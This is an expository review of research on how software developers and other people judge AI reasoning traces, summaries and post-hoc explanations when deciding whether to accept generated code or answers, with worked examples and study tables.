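# How software developers judge AI explanations when reviewing and debugging generated code

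## What developers see and how their judgment is measured

AI coding assistants are programs that follow instructions in ordinary language to write, change and review source code. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are among the best known. A developer who uses one must still decide whether to accept the result, repair it, ask for another attempt or discard it. Programmers have long made such decisions about each other's work in code review, where a second person reads a proposed change before it is added to the shared program. With an assistant, the developer who asked for the code is often the first person to read it and sometimes the only one.

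Many current assistants run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long stretch of intermediate text before the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes this text as internal reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that help the model plan and compare alternatives. Some assistants display part of this text beside the code, which may help developers catch faulty code or may only make them readier to accept whatever they get. The evidence is mostly indirect, because few researchers have shown programmers a reasoning model's text and most have tested other kinds of explanation.

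### Four kinds of text

A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces before its answer, as shown to a user. It can be long and can contain false starts and abandoned approaches. A trace summary is a shortened version shown in its place.

A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, to describe or justify it, and can come from a different model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications for answers from DeepSeek R1.

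A review comment is a remark by a colleague or a model on a particular line or change, usually pointing to a possible fault. Like a post-hoc explanation, it comes after the code, but it is meant to criticize the code, whereas a post-hoc explanation usually supports it. A developer can go wrong by acting on a false alarm or by taking the absence of a comment as a sign that a line is sound.

The layout of a reasoning trace matters as well as its content. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from its "reasoning representation", the form users see, such as a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of subproblems.

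### What coding tools display in 2026

Developers who use commercial models rarely see a full trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. A program can get a summary instead, which a different model writes. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return this summary by default, while newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return it only on request.

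Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding assistant, also shows developers little of the model's reasoning by default. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, thinking summaries are hidden unless the developer turns them on, and a collapsed stub appears in their place. Once they are on, pressing Ctrl+O expands them. The same shortcut opens a transcript viewer that shows tool use and execution in detail, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A developer can check this record of the assistant's actions against the files and test results, but nobody outside Anthropic can check a summary against the hidden reasoning trace.

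OpenAI gives Codex users more settings. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists one for the detail of the reasoning summary (auto, concise, detailed or none), one that hides reasoning altogether, and one that displays raw reasoning if the model emits it. Another optional setting selects the model for the `/review` command, so the model that reviews the code can differ from the one that wrote it. Raw reasoning is mainly a feature of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how programs can return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight model, and notes that its hosted models do not currently offer this.

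Editors that carry other companies' models decide for themselves how to display the models' thinking. GitHub Copilot began showing thinking tokens from Claude models in chat, according to a February 2026 changelog entry in a copy hosted by CoCalc. These are presumably summaries, given Anthropic's rule about raw text. In the editor Zed, a change titled *agent_ui* made thinking blocks open almost fully by default and scroll as the text arrives. Users can also set the blocks to be always open or always closed.

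Two developers with the same model can therefore read quite different things beside the same code. One who leaves Claude Code on its default settings sees the assistant's messages but no reasoning text. A closing message that describes finished changes is in effect a post-hoc explanation, so experiments on post-hoc explanations are closer to daily practice than they may seem. Researchers who want full traces have to use models that expose them. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 for this reason, and had a second model shorten its traces to imitate what users of the closed models see.

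### Faithfulness, and a good explanation of bad code

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. A trace may not show how the code came about, though readers easily assume it does because it comes before the code and looks like working notes. Lim and colleagues point to earlier work in which step-by-step explanations did not reflect the factors behind the model's predictions, and Palod and colleagues cite demonstrations that a model can reach a correct answer even when its trace means nothing to a reader. A summary may also differ from the trace it summarizes. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't test this claim because they don't have the raw text.

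Correctness is a separate matter from faithfulness. The following invented function should return the highest average of any `k` neighbouring values in a list:

```python
def highest_average(values, k):
    best = None
    for start in range(len(values) - k):
        average = sum(values[start:start + k]) / k
        if best is None or average > best:
            best = average
    return best
```

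Suppose the assistant adds this explanation: "The last full window begins k places before the end of the list, so the loop runs up to len(values) - k and never reads past the end."

A careful reader will find nothing plainly false in the explanation. In a list of four values with `k` equal to 2, the last window does begin at position 2, since Python counts positions from 0. But `range(2)` yields only 0 and 1, so the loop never examines the last window. For the values 1, 2, 3, 10, the function returns 2.5 instead of 6.5. This is an off-by-one error, and the limit should have been `len(values) - k + 1`. For 9, 5, 4, 2, the function correctly returns 7, so a developer who tries only one example may well miss the error.

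The developer cannot tell from the text whether the explanation is faithful. The model may have settled the limit by a step of this kind and slipped when turning it into Python, or it may have reproduced a familiar loop and added the sentence afterwards. For finding the bug, it makes no difference. She needed a reason to test the end of the list, and the explanation instead assured her that this part was correct. Lim and colleagues make the general point that a trace can be accurate or faithful and still leave a user unable to locate an error. An unfaithful trace would also have been useful here if it had mentioned the missing window. Programmers who read real traces have also found flaws in the traces themselves.

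### What the experiments measure

To study such judgments, researchers need code or answers whose correctness they know but participants do not. The two basic measures are the acceptance of correct code, the share of correct pieces that developers approve, and the false acceptance rate, the share of faulty pieces they approve.

Palod and colleagues report a related quantity that is easy to confuse with the rate of false acceptance. They define false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user judged it correct. The numerator is the same and the denominator differs:

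- false acceptance rate = faulty pieces accepted ÷ all faulty pieces
- false trust = faulty pieces accepted ÷ all pieces accepted

False trust depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is almost never wrong, false trust will be close to zero even among developers who approve everything, although their false acceptance rate is 100%.

Confidence is how sure a person is of a particular judgment, while stated trust is a person's rating of the AI itself on a questionnaire. Calibration is how closely confidence or trust matches how often the judgment or the AI is right. When developers are well calibrated, the judgments they make with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Neither rating can replace a measure of acceptance, because a developer may report little trust in an assistant and still approve most of what it writes.

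Time is the hardest measure to interpret. When developers take longer with an explanation, they may be spending the extra time checking the code or just reading the explanation. Their own estimates of how long they took may also differ from the recorded time.

Some experiments also ask people to locate the error. Lim and colleagues planted one error in each of 42 reasoning traces for arithmetic, factual and logical problems. Participants pointed to the faulty step and chose the type of error from five options, only two of which the researchers had used. This separates people who have found the error from those who only suspect there is one. However, it tests whether people can find errors in reasoning, which is a different skill from finding errors in code.

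Studies also differ in what participants may do to check the AI's answer. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong and checking would have shown the error. Palod and colleagues deliberately ruled out checking by giving high school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most could not solve, so that participants would have to judge the answers by their explanations. This design isolates the effect of explanations well, but a participant who accepted a wrong answer had no available check to neglect, whereas a developer can usually run the code.

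Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) treat how professionals check AI-generated code in practice as an open question. Their paper, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, is a registered report, a study plan that researchers publish before they have results. They distinguish direct evaluation, in which the developer works to understand the code, from indirect evaluation, such as asking an AI to criticise or test it. Earlier work that they build on found that programmers read the code, ran it, relied on automatic checks in the editor and looked up documentation. An experiment that lets developers only read the code covers one of these methods.

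### Agreement is not discrimination

Suppose two similar groups of developers judge the same 200 generated functions, half of which are faulty. Only one group sees explanations. These counts are invented.

| | Developers accept | Developers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct (100) | 60 without explanation, 75 with | 40 without explanation, 25 with |
| Code is faulty (100) | 40 without explanation, 55 with | 60 without explanation, 45 with |

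Acceptance rose from 100 functions to 130, and the increase consists of 15 correct functions and 15 faulty ones. Both groups judged 120 functions correctly. The first group accepted 60 correct functions and rejected 60 faulty ones, while the second accepted 75 and rejected 45. The explanations made developers more likely to accept code, but no better at telling good code from bad. A higher acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an explanation helps.

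Overall accuracy can also mislead. If the acceptance rates stay the same but 180 of the 200 functions are correct and only 20 are faulty, the number of right judgments rises from 120 without explanations to 144 with them, an apparent gain of 12 percentage points. Accuracy rises because developers accept more functions and most of the functions are correct. They have not become better at telling which ones are faulty, and they now accept 11 faulty functions instead of 8. An experiment in which the AI is never wrong cannot detect false acceptance at all.

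Palod and colleagues addressed this difficulty by making the AI wrong on four of the eight problems that each participant saw. People who encounter errors in half the answers may be more watchful than a developer who encounters them in one answer out of twenty, so the rate at which participants accept wrong answers in the laboratory does not directly apply to the workplace.

### The experiment that would settle it

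The direct test would be a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that a difference in results can be attributed to the condition. Developers would judge pieces of code, some faulty, with or without the reasoning trace. Each piece would appear in both conditions, but no developer would see it twice. Additional groups could read a trace summary or a post-hoc explanation, since most products display one of these.

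The faults would have to be the model's own, and the traces would have to come from the same runs. If a researcher planted a bug in correct code, the trace would still describe the correct version, and an attentive developer could find the bug by comparing the trace with the code. This would make the trace look more useful than it is. Lim and colleagues planted errors because natural ones are hard to control, and so they knew exactly where each error was. With natural faults, researchers would need hidden tests and expert readers to locate the errors.

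Participants should be free to run and test the code, and should have an incentive to judge it well. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. The trace would count as helpful if participants accepted incorrect code less often without a comparable drop in how often they accepted correct code. If they accepted both more often, as in the invented table, the trace would only have made them more willing to accept code.

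Researchers would also need to record developers' experience beforehand, and years of work are a coarse measure of it. In a Finnish survey by Määttä and colleagues, nearly half of the 163 respondents had less than ten years of experience, a bracket that includes both new graduates and developers with nine years of experience. Researchers should also record how well each developer knows the programming language and the codebase.

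Such a trial would need about 170 judgments of faulty code in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 15-point difference in the trace's effect between junior and senior developers would take roughly four times as many. Both figures assume that the judgments are independent, but several judgments by one person are not, so the real requirement is higher.

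## Programmers rating the reasoning traces of six models

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had 21 graduate students rate the reasoning traces that six models produced for programming tasks. The students had backgrounds in computer science and knew Python. The models, released between late 2024 and mid-2025, were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's QwQ, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

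### What the raters read and scored

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that require common libraries to handle files, tables, charts and the like. Xue and colleagues drew 100 at random, 14 from the benchmark's hard set and 86 standard ones. A hard task needs more than two libraries, has a longer than average solution and is solved by models less than half the time. Each model attempted every task, which gave 600 traces with 3,772 steps, or about six per trace.

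Raw traces are long and hard to rate, so the researchers asked every model to lay out its reasoning in numbered steps. They did this even for DeepSeek-R1, which returns its raw trace separately from its answer. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's raw traces, so the steps from that model must be text it wrote for display. The raters therefore read something closer to a tidy plan than to a raw trace.

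Traces that models produce without such an instruction look different. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, collected 1,150 of them from five open models, and two experienced programmers labelled what the models were doing in each passage. They found 15 kinds of action, from restating the task to writing unit tests. In one passage, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 writes "Hmm" and then states that the `popitem` method of a Python `defaultdict` removes the least frequently used item. It actually removes the most recently added one. Halim and colleagues labelled this "knowledge recall" because they were recording what the models did, not whether it was right. A numbered plan might include the unsuitable method but omit the sentence that reveals the mistake.

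The students who worked for Xue and colleagues each received a text file of ten tasks. Each task description was followed by the six models' reasoning, labelled only by number. The researchers saved the models' final solutions separately, and their account of the rating files mentions neither code nor test results, so the raters seem to have judged the reasoning without seeing the program. They also did not have to decide whether to accept any code. After about ten minutes of training, they spent 12 to 15 minutes on each task, or roughly two minutes per trace.

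They gave each trace three scores:

- efficiency = steps that advance the solution ÷ all steps
- logical consistency = steps that follow from the one before ÷ all steps after the first
- completeness = requirements that the trace addresses ÷ all requirements in the task

For completeness, the raters had to draw up the list of requirements themselves from the task description.

### How closely the raters agreed

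Xue and colleagues report that three people rated each task. That would require 300 ratings for the 100 tasks, but 21 raters with ten tasks each would produce only 210, and the paper does not explain the difference.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which sets the differences between raters against the differences between the things they rate. Their version is

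ICC(1,k) = (MS_B − MS_W) ÷ MS_B

where MS_B measures how much the scores vary from one rated item to the next, MS_W measures how much they vary among the raters of the same item, and k is the number of raters, here three. If the three always gave the same score, MS_W would be zero and the coefficient would be 1. If they disagreed about a single item as much as the items differed from each other, it would be about 0. The values were 0.926 for efficiency, 0.934 for logical consistency and 0.863 for completeness.

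These figures are high, but they describe the average of three people's scores, and a developer usually reads a trace alone. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.68. On the scale Xue and colleagues use, 0.68 is only "moderate", so individual readers differ most over whether a trace covers everything the task asked for.

Some of the agreement may also come from easy cases. The coefficient rises when a few items are plainly much worse than the rest, as some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were because its reasoning often broke off mid-sentence. Three people will readily agree that half a plan is incomplete, but they may agree less often about one missing requirement in a plan that otherwise looks fine.

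### The flaws in the traces

Xue and colleagues then sorted the flaws that the raters had marked. A trace can have more than one, so the shares overlap.

| Kind of flaw | Share of the 600 traces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 44.5% | Reasoning that breaks off, a requirement left out |
| Missing edge cases (part of completeness) | 32.17% | No check for an empty list or a missing file |
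| Efficiency | 33.5% | Going back and forth between the same options |
| Redundancy (part of efficiency) | 23.33% | Restating the task or the plan |
| Logic | 7.5% | A step that contradicts an earlier one, a misread requirement |

The edge-case figure corresponds to 193 traces. In 104 of them, the model did not plan to check its input values, for instance their type or format, and in 43 it overlooked boundary values such as zero or an empty collection.

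Logical flaws were the rarest problem in the traces and the one a reader is most likely to notice when reading from top to bottom. Omissions were far more common, and a reader can find them only by comparing the trace with the task.

Task 458 is a good example. The model had to load a string of JSON (a common text format for data) and double every number in it. This included numbers in lists and numbers inside longer pieces of text, which the task said to find with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The result had to be a table with one row, or an empty table if the input was empty or invalid. The model's plan had five steps: understand the problem; double numbers and numeric strings, going through lists item by item; keep the original keys as column names; build the table; handle edge cases. For an invented input, the plan would work out like this:

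| Value in the input | What the task requires | What the plan produces |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| [1, 2] | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |
| "7" | "14" | "14" |
| "2 apples and 3 pears" | "4 apples and 6 pears" | "2 apples and 3 pears" |

The plan has no step for numbers inside longer text, so code written to it would fail any test with a number in the middle of a sentence. This omission is easy to miss because the phrase "numeric strings" in step 2 seems to cover such numbers. The plan would still score well on logical consistency, since each step follows from the one before. It would also score fairly well on completeness, since a rater who listed six requirements and found five of them would give it 0.83.

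Some flaws in the count are less clear than this one. Task 1082 is to compute the correlation between students' scores and their grades, and to return a special value if the table has fewer than two rows. Xue and colleagues list the model's plan under missing edge cases because it did not check for missing columns or non-numeric scores. A reviewer might well want those checks, but the task as the paper presents it does not require them, and code without them can still pass the benchmark's tests.

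### Complete traces beside failing code

The models' code failed much more often than the ratings would suggest.

| Model | Mean completeness | Passed, standard tasks | Passed, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.994 | 42% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.989 | 37% | 14% |
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 56% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.958 | 29% | 21% |
| QwQ | 0.903 | 40% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.830 | 28% | 14% |

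DeepSeek-R1 addressed nearly every requirement in its reasoning but solved two of the 14 hard tasks. This is partly because a trace is scored on the fraction of requirements it addresses, while the code must pass every test. Missing one requirement therefore lowers the trace's score only slightly but can make the code fail the task.

Xue and colleagues also measured the correlation between completeness and failure using Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The coefficient was −0.219 on hard tasks and −0.096 on standard ones. The negative values mean that code with a less complete trace failed more often, but the link is weak.

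A developer can learn little about whether code is correct from how complete its trace is. Suppose she has 200 pieces of code, 100 of them faulty, and accepts only the 100 with the more complete traces. If the correlation between completeness and correctness is 0.219, she accepts about 39 faulty pieces and rejects about 39 correct ones. At 0.096, each number is about 45, and if she tossed a coin it would be about 50. This is a simplified case, and nobody would review code this way.

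The data give little support to the researchers' conclusion that complete reasoning matters more on harder tasks. The study used 14 hard tasks and six models, so the figure for hard tasks rests on at most 84 traces. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to almost zero, which includes the −0.096 found for the standard tasks.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more telling, I think it fair to say, than the correlations.

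Xue and colleagues took 26 tasks on which o3-mini had produced flawed reasoning and failing code, and had the model rewrite the reasoning, once with hints about the kind of flaw and once without. The new traces got nearly perfect ratings, with a mean completeness of 0.988 with hints and 0.980 without. But the new code solved only two of the tasks, one with hints and one without. Xue and colleagues call self-correction effective because the new reasoning was so good. However, a developer who relies on the trace could be misled, because the almost flawless reasoning came with code that mostly still failed.

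The length of a trace is no better as a guide. On hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.10 when it failed, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ tended to succeed with fewer steps. These patterns rest on a handful of successes per model and disappeared on standard tasks. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 Python tasks, without human readers, and found that models with longer traces were not reliably more accurate. One trace ran to 7,430 tokens for a 12-line function. When the researchers had a model write the code from only the first half of each stored trace, correctness did not drop significantly. A developer who reads a long trace to the end may therefore be spending time on text that made little difference to the code.

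### Sound reasoning with wrong code, and the reverse

Code can also fail because it does not follow the model's reasoning. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. CoderEval, where the model writes a single Python function from an open-source project, supplied 690 pairs. The other 333 came from the part of SWE-bench where the model adds a feature to an existing project. Annotators judged whether the reasoning was sound, and tests showed whether the code worked.

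| | Code passed | Code failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions, sound reasoning | 170 | 12 | 7% |
| Single functions, flawed reasoning | 25 | 483 | 95% |
| New features, sound reasoning | 15 | 44 | 75% |
| New features, flawed reasoning | 0 | 274 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues state that 18.5% of sound reasoning came with wrong code, but their own counts give 56 cases out of 241, or 23%. Both figures combine two kinds of task with different results. For single functions, sound reasoning nearly always led to working code, while for new features it usually did not. A new feature often requires coordinated changes in several files, which leaves more room for the code to depart from the plan. The models solved only 15 out of 333 of these tasks, so better models would presumably show fewer mismatches.

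The opposite mismatch was less common. Of the 210 pieces of code that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with flawed reasoning, and all 25 were single functions. A developer who rejected code whenever she found a mistake in the reasoning would have discarded them.

On single functions, the soundness of the reasoning matched the correctness of the code far more closely here than in the ratings that Xue and colleagues collected. This is probably because the annotators who examined failed code had a correct solution and the error messages, and were looking for the cause of the failure. For DeepSeek-R1 on single functions, they judged all 70 traces with passing code sound and all 160 with failing code flawed. Such a clean split suggests that knowing the result influenced their judgment. A developer reviewing new code has no correct solution and, at first, no error message, so her position is closer to that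 of the raters who saw only the task and the reasoning, although she also has the code and can run it.

In one example, someone could check the trace line by line and still miss the bug. The task was to remove the trailing separator, which on Linux is a slash, from each path in a list that was longer than one character. The model's reasoning contained only this step. Its code called `rstrip`, which removes every slash at the end, so `docs//` would become `docs`. The tests required removing only one slash, leaving `docs/`. "Remove the trailing separator" could describe either behavior, so a reader would need the code, or a test with two slashes, to tell which one the model chose.

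Zhang and colleagues blame the task description in this case, and they trace 53.6% of the problems they found to similarly unclear or missing information. The model's misunderstandings and bad planning account for 40.1%. They advise developers to check the reasoning and the code separately. This advice is sensible, but it means more reading, and they did not test whether developers who follow it catch more bugs.

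### Programmers with and without the trace

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown programmers the same code with and without a reasoning model's trace. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) is the closest study of code reviewers, but it varied the level of explanation and did not use reasoning traces.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared two ways of displaying a record of a coding agent's work. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered questions about ten real sessions. They saw each session either as the ordinary log of OpenCode, a terminal-based coding agent, or in VibeTrace, a visual display the researchers built. The researchers report that VibeTrace helped people understand the sessions and locate errors more accurately and quickly. Because everyone saw the record in some form, the experiment does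 not show whether having it is better than having only the code.

*Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on when developers read traces at all. The researchers surveyed 36 people, 26 from a large technology company and 10 software engineering students, and interviewed four of them. Each participant read one request to the coding agent Cline, along with its reasoning and answer, and described their own habits. Many found the reasoning too long or too technical, and one compared it to the agent "talking to itself". Several ignored it and judged the answer themselves. One engineer said the reasoning got in his way when the output was correct but became important when the output contained errors.

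This is a sensible way to save time, but the developer has to notice the error first. The trace may then help explain it. With a bug like the one in task 458, where the code would run and return a plausible table, nothing would prompt the developer to open the trace. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether respondents could tell good answers from bad ones. Still, it suggests that a trial comparing developers with and without the trace should record who read it, because many of those given the trace might never look at it.

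## Experiments that varied the reasoning trace on tasks other than code

Researchers have run randomized trials that varied the reasoning trace for exam problems and hiring decisions, but not yet for code. Applying the results to developers therefore requires further argument.

### Do traces make people accept wrong answers?

In the false-trust study by Palod and colleagues, 125 participants judged an AI's answers to exam problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either DeepSeek R1's full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a dual explanation giving reasons for and against the answer.

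| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The gap shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything would have a gap of zero.

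Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures support this weakly for one-sided explanations and not for traces. People who read the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was lower with the trace (41.9%) than without any explanation (47.3%), although they report that traces significantly increased it.

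A larger study could still find harm, because each percentage rests on about 100 judgments. The 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on false acceptance runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, even when judgments by the same person are treated as independent. The rise in acceptance of correct answers is better supported, with an interval of about 2 to 28 points. Palod and colleagues did not test either difference, because their regression compares every group with the dual-explanation group.

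Some of the trace's value seems to have come from unclear traces, which were a useful warning that the answer might be wrong. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A clear trace was poor evidence that the answer was right, since the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with traces rated helpful were wrong.

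One-sided explanations give readers less warning that an answer may be wrong. DeepSeek V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, so it defended wrong answers too. Participants found these explanations helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces.

### Reasons for and against an answer

For the dual explanation, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words each on why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect. The prompt did not reveal whether the answer was correct. In one example, the AI had chosen the right value of an integral from four options. The case against it listed mistakes that would have led to a different answer, such as a sign error that would have produced option B. The AI had made none of these mistakes, so this part of the explanation is closer to a list of things to check than a list of faults.

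Participants who read dual explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. Those who read one-sided explanations had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The dual group also judged more answers correctly than the group without explanations (p = 0.032).

However, the dual explanation did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the full trace did. Both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, but the trace group accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers and about 7 points more of the wrong ones. The dual explanation therefore made people more cautious than the trace did, which is useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that only the dual explanation improved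 people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

It is also unclear which feature of the dual explanation made the difference. It could be up to twice as long as the one-sided explanation, and the extra reading may have slowed people down. A fairer test would compare it with an explanation that gives two arguments for the answer.

### When people can contribute something of their own

Most participants in the false-trust study had little to rely on except the explanation. The reasoning helped less in two larger experiments, where people could work on the problem themselves or knew something that the AI did not.

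In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A chat assistant appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering. The assistant was right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who always copied its answers would have scored five.

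| Text shown | Mean score out of 10 | Participants' own estimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust but did not change scores. The full trace raised trust by about as much but lowered scores by 0.7 of a problem, or about half a standard deviation. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the full-trace group overestimated its score the most.

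The full-trace group also differed from the other two groups in ways besides the trace. The researchers took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, whose raw reasoning is open, and used GPT-5 for the other groups. They chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the two may still write differently. Participants in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues regard the comparison between the summary and the answer alone as the cleanest. In that comparison, the summary increased trust but did not improve performance.

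The scores also don't show how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, because the paper does not report results separately for the problems the AI got wrong. Participants' own descriptions give some indication. In the full-trace group, 35% described taking the AI's answers with little checking, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer first and comparing it with the AI's reasoning.

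In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 participants to act as hiring managers and paid them 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

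Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, and the others saw either a short or a long version of the AI's reasoning. Both versions were edited from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they were closer to trace summaries than to raw traces. The long version contained three lines of thought that led to the same recommendation, and the short version contained only the first.

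| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information as the AI | Agreement, with the additional rating | Gain in accuracy from the additional rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When people had the additional rating, those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often, and the rating improved their accuracy less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. The higher agreement fits this conclusion, but the smaller gain may be partly because people who saw the reasoning had less room to improve. Seeing it made them slightly more accurate when they had the same information as the AI. The length of the text did not affect agreement.

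The three studies seem to conflict, perhaps because their participants differed in how well they could do the task without the AI's reasoning. The reasoning helped exam takers recognize right answers, left scores on logic problems unchanged or lowered them, and made hiring managers draw less on what they knew. Even within the false-trust study, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 59% of the answers correctly with the trace and 47% without any explanation. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged 64% correctly with the trace and 80% without. Few participants claimed such knowledge, so the second comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the larger experiments, where the AI's reasoning seems to have replaced some of people's own.

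### The formats people like and the formats that expose errors

Lim and colleagues compared formats for presenting reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed each person the same problem in six formats, some with a planted error. GPT-5 wrote all six versions in response to different prompts, so participants read text written for display, not the model's hidden trace. The versions averaged about four steps.

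| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Majority result of five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

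More people preferred the plan than any other format, yet they found little more than half of the errors in it, compared with nearly all of the errors in plain steps. This may be because a plan describes what the model will do before showing the work, so readers have to compare two pieces of text to find where they differ, while they can check plain steps from top to bottom. This explanation is a guess, since the prompts also changed the wording and the level of detail.

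The differences in locating errors are more convincing than those in false alarms. Each participant judged each format once, and the rates correspond to about 21 of 22 errors located with plain steps and 12 of 21 with plans. The same calculation gives two false alarms out of 26 with plain steps and five out of 26 with plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People were partly right about which format helped them. The series of subproblems got the most votes for locating errors, 13 out of 50, and it came second in how well people actually located them, but it also led to the most false alarms. Other self-reports were less reliable. In the LSAT experiment, people who said they monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

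How certain a model sounds can also affect whether people accept its answers. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people to accept or reject a model's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw, and it sometimes ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the last sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt, a difference at least as large as the one made by a factual error in the reasoning. In the Miami example the answer was right even when the reasoning was flawed, so accepting it was not a mistake, and the result does not show how often tone leads people to accept something false.

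### What carries over to programming

Because the exam takers could not check the answers, their acceptance rates are weak evidence of what developers would approve after running tests. Developers are unlikely to accept code that fails a test, even if the explanation is persuasive. The trace should also help them less in recognizing correct code, since they can see that it works.

Tests would probably also reduce the overconfidence seen in the LSAT experiment, where participants got no feedback on their answers. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a follow-up that would measure this effect by having people do the same kind of task with and without a quick way to check their answers, such as a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code).

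This objection applies less to the hiring experiment than to the others. Participants could overrule the AI without effort, because they could see a rating on the screen that they knew it lacked. They had also already made their own decision and were paid to be right. Reasoning still made them agree with the AI more often. Writing a test takes more effort than reading a number, so being able to test code is weak protection against being swayed by an AI's reasoning.

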